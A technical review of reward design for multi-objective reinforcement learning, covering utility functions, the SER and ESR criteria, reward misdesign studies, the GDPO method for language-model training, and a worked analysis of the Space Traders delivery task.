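# Reward design for agents with several objectives: when an engineered reward can teach a chosen policy, and when it cannot

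## Agents with several objectives and how they learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. Reward design means choosing those numbers so that the agent behaves as its designer wants. For a single goal, such as winning at chess, this can be as simple as giving a reward of 1 for a win. It gets harder when the designer wants a particular balance between several goals. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operator wants power, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. They describe the common practice as setting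 a penalty for floods and a reward for power, training the agent, looking at what it does, and then adjusting the numbers and trying again.

### The decision problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state (such as the water level and the season) and the agent picks an action (such as how far to open the gates). The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent then receives the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

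A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state, while a randomised one may choose different actions on different visits. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. In a task with no fixed end, that sum could grow without limit, so the usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. Tasks that stop after a fixed number of steps usually don't use discounting.

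Because transitions involve chance, one policy can produce different returns in different episodes, so the ordinary goal is to maximize the expected return, the average over many episodes. For this ordinary case, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) cites a theorem that some optimal policy is always deterministic and depends only on the current state. Neither property is guaranteed if the designer combines several objectives by anything other than a weighted sum.

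A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from an ordinary Markov decision process only in its reward, which is a vector with one entry per objective. A MOMDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, R⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the transition probabilities, γ is the discount factor, μ gives the probability of starting in each state, and R is a reward function that gives d numbers at every step, with d at least 2. Returns are therefore vectors too.

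### From vectors to a preference

Two vectors, unlike two numbers, cannot always be ranked. One policy Pareto-dominates another if its return is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. For example, a return of (4, 4) dominates (3, 4), but neither (4, 4) nor (9, 1) dominates the other. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. Dominance cannot rank the policies on the front, so someone has to state a preference to choose among them.

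The utility function u turns a vector of returns into a single number. Roijers and colleagues require only that u be monotonically increasing, meaning that doing better on one objective without doing worse on another never lowers the utility.

The simplest choice is a set of linear weights, u(v) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ and so on. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a mining company digs up several minerals, each objective is the number of kilos of one mineral, and the weights are the market prices. Because a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, the designer can apply the weights to each reward vector as it arrives and give the agent one number per step. This turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve.

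The drawback of a weighted sum is that some policies are not optimal under any weights. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three actions that return (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the actions score 1 + 8w, 4 and 9 − 8w. The better of the two lopsided actions always scores at least 5, so no weights make the balanced action best, though somebody may well want it. The mine owner, for example, might prefer a site with both minerals, even one with less in the ground, because it keeps clients with different interests at least partly satisfied. An owner with this preference has a non-linear utility, even if nobody has written it down.

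The main non-linear case in what follows is the threshold utility. It first demands a minimum on one objective and then maximises another:

u(v) = v₂ if v₁ > c, and −∞ otherwise.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, apply this rule to a delivery task, where v₁ is the probability of completing the delivery, v₂ is the negative travel time, and c is 0.88. The agent should be as quick as possible, provided that more than 88% of deliveries succeed. This kind of rule is called thresholded lexicographic ordering, or TLO. It is easy to explain to a client, but a policy's value changes abruptly at the threshold. A policy with a success rate of 0.881 is judged on speed, while one with 0.879 is worthless however fast it is.

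### Average first or utility first

Once returns vary by chance, the designer also has to settle when to apply u. One option is to average the return vectors over many episodes and take the utility of that average. This is the scalarised expected return, or SER:

SER = u( E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] )

The other option is to take the utility of each episode's own return and then average the utilities. This is the expected scalarised return, or ESR:

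ESR = E[ u( Σ γᵗ rₜ ) ]

Here rₜ is the reward vector at step t and E stands for the average over episodes. Hayes and colleagues use the example of a commuter. SER fits if the employer lets early days make up for late ones, while ESR fits if the employer fines every late arrival, because each journey then has to work on its own. Their other example for ESR is a patient who will undergo a treatment once and isn't helped by a good average across other people. By contrast, *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that runs many video-editing jobs a day and cares about average power consumption, throughput and delay.

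With linear weights the two criteria coincide, because E[w·R] = w·E[R] for any random return R. With a non-linear u they can differ greatly. In the three-action problem, Kim and colleagues use the sum of the logarithms of the two returns as the utility, which ranks vectors by their product. A policy that tosses a fair coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) has an average return of (5, 5), with a product of 25, while the balanced action has a product of 16. The coin toss is therefore the best policy under SER, even though every episode is lopsided. No deterministic policy in this problem does as well under SER, so the best policy has to randomise. ESR scores each episode separately, so the coin toss gets a product of 9 every time and the balanced action is better, with 16.

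The threshold utility separates the criteria even more sharply. In each episode a delivery either arrives or fails, so the first entry of the return is 1 or 0. Under SER, a policy that succeeds nine times in ten averages 0.9, which is above the 0.88 threshold. Under ESR, each failed episode scores −∞, which makes the average score −∞ too, so only a policy that never fails is acceptable.

### Q-learning, with numbers and with vectors

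Q-learning is the standard algorithm that most of this work builds on. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. The entry is an estimate of the reward still to come if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step the algorithm compares the old entry with the reward that has just arrived plus the discounted value of the best entry in the next state, and moves the old entry a little way towards that figure:

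Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the move. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.01, so each new experience closes 1% of the gap. During training, the agent sometimes tries actions that look inferior, because otherwise it would never find out that an estimate was too low. After training, it follows the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest entry in each state. The algorithm never estimates the transition probabilities, which affect it only through the averages that build up in the table.

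The update is based on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. This recursion works because rewards add up, so the best way to continue from a state does not depend on the rewards the agent has already collected.

Multi-objective Q-learning stores a vector in each cell of the table, with one estimate per objective, and updates each objective separately by the same rule. That rule takes a maximum over actions, but a set of vectors has no largest member. The algorithm therefore applies the utility function to each action's vector and treats the action with the highest utility as the best one, both when it acts and when it updates the table. Suppose that in some state three actions have estimates of (0.95, −10), (0.90, −7) and (0.80, −2), where the first number is the chance of success and the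 second is the time taken, written as a negative number. If the utility function sets a threshold of 0.88 for the chance of success, the third action is ruled out, although it is by far the quickest, and the algorithm chooses the second because it is quicker than the first.

The utility function applies to the return of a whole episode, but the vector in the table covers only the part still to come. The algorithm therefore adds the rewards the agent has already collected before it ranks the actions. Under the rule in Vamplew and colleagues, the agent chooses the action a with the highest u(P + Q(s, a)), where P is the sum of the rewards so far.

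### Why the agent has to remember its rewards

With linear weights, P does not change the ranking of actions because it adds the same constant, w·P, to every action's score. With any other utility, the ranking can change with P, so the best action in a state can depend on the agent's reward history as well as on the state.

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) show this with a two-step problem. The agent starts in state s₀, where any action leads to state s₁ and gives a reward of either (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. In s₁, one action gives (4, 0) and the other gives (0, 4), and then the episode ends. The utility is the smaller of the two objectives' total rewards, and the criterion is ESR.

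A policy that depends only on the state must choose the (4, 0) action in s₁ with the same probability p, whatever the first reward was. In half of the episodes the first reward was (0, 4), so the (4, 0) action brings the total to (4, 4), with a utility of 4, while the other action brings it to (0, 8), with a utility of 0. In the other half the first reward was (4, 0), so the (4, 0) action gives a utility of 0 and the other action gives 4. The average utility is ½·4p + ½·4(1 − p) = 2 for every value of p, so randomising does not help. A policy that also depends on the first reward can always choose the opposite one next, so every episode ends at (4, 4) and the average utility is 4.

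This result depends on the criterion. Under SER, an agent that chooses its action in s₁ by a fair coin flip has average totals of (4, 4), which gives a utility of 4 without memory. A deterministic policy that sees only the state still achieves a utility of at most 2, because its average totals are (6, 2) or (2, 6). Vamplew and Foale chose ESR as the simpler case and note that SER can require memory too.

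The effect also occurs when rewards are deterministic. Kim and colleagues suppose that the agent in their three-action example received (2, 0) on an earlier step. The three actions then give totals of (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27. The best action under ESR changes from the balanced one to the one that gives (1, 9), even though the state and the actions are the same.

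The standard remedy is the augmented state, which combines the environment's state with the discounted sum of the rewards so far in the episode. It is written (sₜ, Σ γⁱ rᵢ), where the sum is over the steps before t. The agent learns a separate row of the table for each combination of state and running total. This makes the table larger, and the agent still needs to observe rewards, or a stand-in for them, after training. Vamplew and Foale mention some special cases where the policy can ignore the running total because it is always the same on arrival at a given state. These include fully deterministic environments and tasks that give no reward until the final step.

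The agent can keep its running total in two ways, which suit different criteria. One is to add up the rewards it actually received. For SER, however, Ding and colleagues follow earlier work by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley and use the accumulated expected reward: the algorithm keeps a second table with the average immediate reward of each state and action, and adds up those averages. In the two-step problem, the first step gives (2, 2) on average, so the agent would always arrive in s₁ with a total of (2, 2), whichever reward it had received. This works for SER, where only the average over episodes counts. For ESR, the agent needs to know which reward it received, so using the averages would bring the score back down from 4 to 2.

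### Two senses of "learnable"

A claim that a reward makes a policy learnable can mean two different things. The first is that the policy is optimal, so no other permitted policy scores higher under the given reward and utility function. This is a property of the decision problem, so anyone who knows the transition probabilities can calculate whether it holds, at least in a small problem, without training an agent.

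It can also mean that a given algorithm ends up with the policy. Whether it does depends on the problem, the algorithm and its settings, and results vary by chance between training runs, so the natural check is to run the algorithm many times. Ding and colleagues train an agent twenty times, for 20,000 episodes each, and count how many runs finish with a greedy policy that is best under SER.

With a single objective and a small table, the distinction hardly matters. Q-learning provably converges to optimal behaviour if it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. With several objectives and a non-linear utility, the two senses can differ even in a tiny problem. The delivery task of Vamplew and colleagues has only nine deterministic policies, and comparing their average returns is enough to find the best one under the threshold utility. Their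 analysis shows that multi-objective Q-learning instead settles on a policy that the optimal one Pareto-dominates, with the same success rate but a longer average travel time. More training would not help, because this happens even when every value in the table is exactly right.

Errors in the table can also make the two senses differ. Ding and colleagues point out that a small error does little damage in ordinary Q-learning, because an action wrongly ranked first must be nearly as good as the true best. This no longer holds when the agent uses a threshold. If an action's true success rate is 0.87 but lucky outcomes have raised the estimate to 0.89, the action clears the 0.88 threshold, and the agent may switch to a policy with very different returns.

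## Specifying the objectives and the trade-off wanted

The delivery task came with two objectives and a threshold of 0.88 already chosen. On a real job, the designer has to decide which outcomes count, how to trade them against each other, and over what period to judge them. Better learning can't repair a mistake in these choices, because it only makes the agent better at the wrong task.

### Listing the objectives

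Self-driving cars show how many objectives a designer may have to specify. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. If the designer leaves an outcome out of the reward, the agent isn't trained to take it into account. For example, a car that earns reward for progress but none for comfort may learn to accelerate and brake hard. The opposite mistake is to count an outcome twice. If one penalty covers collisions and another covers repair costs, the reward penalises the same damage twice.

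Designers may also reward behaviour that usually goes with good outcomes, which is a form of reward shaping. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on driving and found that 13 did this, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising lane changes. Such hints can speed up learning, but a penalty for lane changes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. Some methods add hints without changing which policy is best, but Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers in detail and found that none discussed such methods.

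Even one objective can be hard to measure. Suppose a car's reward is the fraction of the route it covers. A car that always stops exactly halfway averages 0.5 per trip, and so does a car that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Yet Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a procedure for reward design. The designer first extracts the fundamental objectives from the task description and finds measurable outcomes for each. The designer then picks a small set of those outcomes that are easy to measure as reward terms, which should remove duplicates, and fits weights to the terms by asking people which results they prefer. This makes the list of terms less haphazard, but the procedure still relies on weights to express the trade-off.

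### Choosing the utility function

Designers usually combine the objectives in a weighted sum, mainly because they can then use ordinary single-reward algorithms. But every pair of weights sets an exchange rate between two objectives, and designers often don't work out what that rate is.

Knox and colleagues checked this by comparing two imaginary cases, one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked. Nine of the papers gave enough detail to calculate both scores, and in seven of them the crash scored higher. A car that had learned such a reward perfectly would choose the drive that ends in a crash over staying parked.

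They also calculated how high the crash risk could be before each reward favored staying parked over driving. Suppose a completed trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −10. Driving then has the same expected score as staying parked when half of all trips end in a crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 15 km. A designer who wanted 100,000 km between crashes would have to make the penalty for a crash about 10,000 times as large as the reward for a completed trip.

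None of the nine rewards set a safety standard as high as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest standard, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still be acceptable. The rewards come from papers published between 2017 and 2020, one of them about a racing video game, so they are weak evidence about cars on the road today. Still, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers were still paying too little attention to reward design, including how to resolve conflicts between objectives.

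A heavy crash penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training, so that the finished agent weighs crashes correctly against its other objectives.

They also suggest pricing everything in money, which at least makes the exchange rates visible. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Other objectives have no accepted price. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) point out in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that moral objectives usually lack a common scale, so a reward that adds them up depends on how the designer happened to scale each one.

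A threshold utility avoids some of this. It suits a designer who can name a minimum that must hold, such as the 88% success rate in the delivery task, but can't say how many minutes a lost parcel is worth. However, exceeding the minimum adds no utility, so an agent that could reach 99% by travelling slightly more slowly will choose the faster route at 88.1%. A policy that only just meets the threshold is therefore a sign that the designer wanted more than the minimum. If no policy reaches the threshold, they all score −∞, and the utility can't be used to choose the least bad one.

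A smooth curve is an alternative to a threshold. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, use one that gives diminishing credit for gains and steeply growing penalties for losses. They report that an agent with this curve solved a toy problem about avoiding side effects faster than an agent with a threshold. The curve rewards improvement on both objectives throughout, but its shape makes the scale of each objective matter even more. If one objective runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 1,000, the second may dominate. Smith and colleagues also warn that an agent with many objectives and a very cautious curve might never act.

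### Choosing the timescale

SER applies the utility function to the long-run average, and ESR applies it to each episode. Mertens and colleagues discuss a third option, which they call the returns of scalarised rewards (RSR), that applies the function to the reward at every step and then adds up the results. RSR suits harm that happens at once, such as a hard impact that injures a passenger when many light bumps would not add up to the same injury. It is also convenient because the agent receives one number per step, which ordinary Q-learning can handle.

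Some tasks involve harm on several timescales. In the main example from Mertens and colleagues, three workers at a small company share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. Each worker does one task a day, and an episode is a month of 30 days. A worker's daily dose is (1 − skill) × the toxicity of the task, plus some random noise, and never less than zero. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

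| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The limits are 25 a day and 400 a month. Since harm is not proportional to dose, the utility functions are S-shaped. If d is a worker's dose on one day and D is the dose over a month, they are:

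u(day) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(0.5(d − 25)))

u(month) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(0.02(D − 400)))

The sums run over the three workers. Each worker adds nearly 1 when their dose is far below the limit, 0.5 when it is at the limit and nearly 0 when it is far above. RSR uses the daily function. ESR applies the monthly function to each month's doses, while SER applies it to the average monthly doses.

The two limits conflict. Only worker 1 can do task 1 without exceeding 25 on an average day, but doing it for 30 days gives that worker a total dose of 525. Rotating the workers doesn't bring everyone below 400 either. Dividing a worker's dose by (1 − skill) gives the toxicity of the task, so these adjusted doses add up to 105 a day, or 3,150 a month, whatever the schedule. If all three workers received exactly 400, their adjusted doses would add up to only 3,100. The most even schedule therefore leaves each of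 them at about 406.

Mertens and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and ran each one three times. Under RSR, the workers mostly stayed on the tasks that matched their skills. This respected the daily limit on average but put worker 1 over the monthly limit. Under ESR, the agent learned a rotation that kept all three workers near 400 a month but sometimes broke the daily limit. Under SER, it rotated workers 1 and 2 to keep them below 400, at the expense of worker 3, the least skilled. The researchers then multiplied the utilities for all three timescales and searched for a good policy with an evolutionary method, which tries many variations of a policy and moves towards the better ones. The resulting policy assigned worker 3 to the most toxic task even more often.

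Some of these differences probably come from the algorithms. Without the noise, the most even rotation scores about 1.4 on the monthly function. Leaving worker 3 on task 1 all month scores about 1.98, because the other two workers are then far below the limit and add almost 1 each. ESR and SER use the same monthly function here, so the even rotation is kinder but isn't the best policy under ESR. The evolutionary search also seems to have missed a better policy. On the combined measure, leaving everyone on the task that matches their skill scores about 11, while leaving worker 3 on task 1 scores about 8.

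The sacrifice of worker 3 also suggests that the utility function was badly chosen. The function adds up the workers' scores, and once a worker is far above the limit, extra exposure barely lowers the total. An employer who wanted to protect everyone could maximise the score of the worst-off worker instead.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that each existing criterion covers only one timescale. They expect the same problem in other fields, such as radiotherapy, where doctors have to limit the damage from each session while making sure that the total dose kills the tumour. The conflict between the daily and monthly limits supports their view that several timescales are needed.

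Their claim about the criteria is too strong, though. A designer could give the agent the daily utility as an extra reward each day and the monthly utility as another at the end of each month. The average return vector would then contain everything in the combined measure, so SER could express it. The agent would have to remember each worker's dose so far, and learning would still be hard, so designers need a good algorithm more than a new criterion.

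### What goes wrong when people write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 experts how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% had used trial and error. To study the effects of trial and error, they used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true goal is for the agent to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

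Booth and colleagues gave thirty people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for an agent in a very simple world. They then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the true goal. 83% of the rewards passed this comparison when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners.

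The most common cause was that people ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One expert chose 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The agent collects these numbers at every step, so earning 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty makes it worthwhile to stand by the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. About 83% of the participants reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Almost all (97%) also added hints, although the available algorithms could learn from the goal alone.

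Trial and error can also fit a reward to one learner. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the true goal. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In their study with experts, 15 of the 22 people whose rewards they could check had tried and dropped a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly easy to fail, since one algorithm is enough, and all of these results come from one toy problem. Still, a successful trial is evidence about the reward and the learner together, and weaker evidence about the reward alone.

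To help catch such errors, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that helps practitioners pick the reward that best matches another person's preferences. To test it, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, with and without the metric. Some of the reward functions came from the collection of Booth and colleagues.

In their Manifund funding proposal, *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley suggest having several people each write a reward for the same task. The agent would treat these rewards as separate objectives and combine them with a utility function, such as the mean, median or worst score. The idea comes from software engineering at NASA in the 1980s, where separate teams wrote the same program so that their mistakes would show up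 as disagreements. The proposal contains no results, but the plan is to start with the rewards from Booth and colleagues and later try rewards written by language models.

The idea depends on different people making different mistakes. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley cite Booth and colleagues as evidence that strongly correlated errors are very unlikely, but 83% of the experts in that study relied on the same flawed way of thinking, which is a reason to doubt the claim. If most of a group reward the agent too highly for standing by the water, the median reward will be too high as well. Rewards written by copies of one language model could well share even more errors.

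Differences in scale are also a problem, as the proposal acknowledges. One expert used rewards of up to 100 and another went no higher than 1, so a plain average would mostly follow the first. If the designer first put the rewards on a common scale, the worst-score rule would at least guard against a mistake that only one expert avoided.

### Language models trained on several rewards

Developers of language models face the same design problem. They often train a model further by reinforcement learning, with one reward for correct answers and others for keeping to a format or a length limit. A popular algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm adds up the rewards of each answer and compares the total with the rest of the group:

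advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the model towards an answer or away from it.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalising the summed rewards can erase differences between them. Suppose the model writes two answers and can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for being short. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns only the reward for being short, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. The gap is twice as large, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. Training therefore reinforces a short, incorrect answer as strongly as a short, correct one.

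Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them up. An answer that beats the other on one reward still gets 0.71, but one that beats it on both gets 1.41. GDPO then rescales the results across the whole training batch to keep them stable.

This also changes the trade-off. Suppose one of four answers is correct but too long, two are short but wrong, and one is wrong and too long. GRPO gives the first three answers the same advantage of 0.5, because each earned one reward. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.63 and the short ones 0.37 each before the final step, because fewer answers were correct than short. If two answers had been correct but long and one short but wrong, the short one would have got 0.63. So even with equal weights, how much correctness counts relative to length varies from question to question.

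GDPO does not always preserve a signal either. If each of three answers earns exactly one of the two rewards, each answer's normalised rewards sum to zero, so every advantage is zero, as with GRPO. Liu and colleagues give this as a case where GDPO yields non-zero advantages, which is true of each reward separately but not of their sum.

The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, tested GDPO and GRPO on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A simpler fix, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, produced no correctly formatted answers.

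The mathematics experiments used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and test. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms GRPO" is true for length but not quite for accuracy. A programming task added a third reward for bug-free code. In that task, GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers than GRPO, and pass rates were about the same.

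Other groups soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026), on prompts for image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), on models that search for information, both cite the loss of distinctions under GRPO as their reason for using it.

Even with better normalisation, the designer must still specify which objective matters more, and weights turned out to be a poor way to do that. Keeping answers short was easy, so the models learned it within about 100 training steps, and their accuracy dropped at first. Liu and colleagues tried to protect accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length. Cutting that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers ran over the limit, and the number changed clearly only at 0.25.

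What worked better was to pay the length reward only when the answer was also correct. This resembles a threshold utility applied to each episode, since length counts for nothing until the answer meets the first requirement. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the results for the 7-billion-parameter model were as follows:

| | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
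| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate rewards, both methods lowered the model's accuracy. Only GDPO with the conditional reward raised accuracy above its original level, but the model then gave more overlong answers than with separate rewards. Changing the weight on length also had a steadier effect once the reward was conditional. The condition set which objective came first, and the weight could then adjust how much the second one counted.

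## A test problem whose best policy ordinary learning misses

A learning algorithm may settle on the wrong policy even if the designer specifies the right trade-off. The delivery task with the 88% threshold, which Vamplew and colleagues devised and named Space Traders, shows how this happens and is small enough to solve by hand. Later studies have used it to test possible fixes.

### The task and its nine policies

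The agent starts on its home planet, A, takes a shipment to planet B and comes back with the payment. It chooses one of three routes for each leg. The direct route is fairly short, but pirates may stop the ship. The indirect route avoids the pirates and always succeeds, but takes longer. Teleportation takes no time but fails more often than the direct route. If either leg fails, the episode ends.

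The first reward is 1 when the agent gets home with the payment and 0 at every other step. The second is the time taken, written as a negative number. A route can take a different time on each leg:

| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Reward on success | Reward on failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 1 | (0, −12) | – | (0, −12) |
| A to B | Direct | 0.9 | (0, −6) | (0, −1) | (0, −5.5) |
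| A to B | Teleport | 0.85 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B to A | Indirect | 1 | (1, −10) | – | (1, −10) |
| B to A | Direct | 0.9 | (1, −8) | (0, −7) | (0.9, −7.9) |
| B to A | Teleport | 0.85 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.85, 0) |

Three routes for each of two legs give nine deterministic policies. Each has a two-letter name, such as DI for direct on the way out and indirect on the way back. A policy's average return is the average reward of the first leg plus the chance of reaching B times the average reward of the second leg. For DI, this gives (0, −5.5) + 0.9 × (1, −10) = (0.9, −14.5).

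| Policy | Average return | Success above 88%? | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | (1, −22) | Yes | – |
| DI | (0.9, −14.5) | Yes | – |
| ID | (0.9, −19.9) | Yes | DI |
| TI | (0.85, −8.5) | No | – |
| IT | (0.85, −12) | No | TI |
| DD | (0.81, −12.61) | No | TI |
| DT | (0.765, −5.5) | No | – |
| TD | (0.765, −6.715) | No | DT |
| TT | (0.7225, 0) | No | – |

Three policies succeed more than 88% of the time, and DI is the fastest of them, so it is the target policy. Any threshold between 85% and 90% would select the same policy.

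DI and ID each include one direct leg and one indirect leg, and both succeed 90% of the time, but DI is 5.4 time units faster on average. The difference comes from both successful trips, which take 16 units under DI and 20 under ID, and failed trips, which end after 1 unit under DI and 19 under ID. A real shipping company might not consider it an advantage to lose a ship sooner, but DI is also faster when only successful trips are counted.

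DI is the best policy under SER only if the agent isn't allowed to randomise. In *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021) consider an agent that picks a policy at random before each trip, choosing TI 65% of the time and II otherwise. Its average return is about (0.90, −13.2), which is slightly better than DI on success and clearly better on time. However, its successful trips take either 10 or 22 units of time, and some users would find that too erratic.

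The best policy also depends on the choice of SER. Under ESR, where a single failure is unacceptable, the best policy is II, which takes 22 units but never fails. Any threshold between 0 and 1 would give the same result. Replacing the score of −∞ for a failed trip with a finite penalty wouldn't make DI the best policy either, because ESR would then be a weighted sum of success and time, and DI isn't the best policy under any weights. Vamplew and colleagues therefore consider SER the more natural criterion when the user requires a certain probability of success.

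### Tracing the algorithm by hand

The agent in these experiments ranks actions by a slightly softer rule than the formula with −∞. It first compares their success values, treating anything above 0.88 as 0.88. If two actions tie, it prefers the faster one, and if they also tie on time, it prefers the one with the higher uncapped success value. The agent therefore takes the fastest route that meets the threshold, or the safest route if none does.

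We can see where multi-objective Q-learning goes wrong by assuming that every value in its table is exactly right. We start at B because the value of each route at A depends on what the agent will do at B.

When the agent reaches B, it adds the accumulated expected reward to the value of each route home. The accumulated reward is (0, −12) after the indirect route, (0, −5.5) after the direct route and (0, 0) after teleportation. The agent therefore compares these totals:

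| Route taken to B | Indirect home | Direct home | Teleport home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | (1, −22) | (0.9, −19.9) | (0.85, −12) |
| Direct | (1, −15.5) | (0.9, −13.4) | (0.85, −5.5) |
| Teleport | (1, −10) | (0.9, −7.9) | (0.85, 0) |

In every row, teleportation misses the threshold, while the other two routes clear it. The direct route is 2.1 units faster than the indirect one, so the agent always takes the direct route home.

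With that choice fixed, the three routes at A have these values:

- Indirect: (0.9, −19.9)
- Direct: (0.81, −12.61)
- Teleport: (0.765, −6.715)

Only the indirect route clears the threshold, so the agent takes it and ends up with ID. It never compares ID with DI, because DI requires the indirect route home, which the agent has already rejected at B.

The error is in the middle row of the table of totals. After a direct trip to B, the totals give a success rate of 1 for going home by the indirect route and 0.9 for the direct route. The true success rates of the two policies, DI and DD, are 0.9 and 0.81. The totals are too high because they average only over trips that reach B, which leaves out the one in ten ships lost on the direct route there. Those losses count towards the 88% requirement.

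An agent that accounted for these losses would need a different threshold at B for each way of arriving. After the indirect route, the threshold is 0.88, because every ship arrives. After the direct route, the trip home must succeed with a probability above 0.88 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.978, and only the indirect route is that safe. After teleportation, the threshold is 0.88 ÷ 0.85, which is more than 1, so no route home could meet it.

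The augmented state doesn't solve this. The accumulated times differ between the three ways of arriving, so the agent can tell them apart and could learn a different route home for each. But the accumulated success reward is 0 in all three cases, as is the sum of the rewards actually received, so the totals give the agent no reason to be more careful after a direct trip. A redesigned reward would have to provide that reason.

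Ding and colleagues call the underlying problem local decision-making. The agent chooses an action using information about its current state and the current episode, while SER depends on all episodes, including those that never reach that state. Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati described the same difficulty in 2007 in work on planning under uncertainty, but researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning had largely overlooked it.

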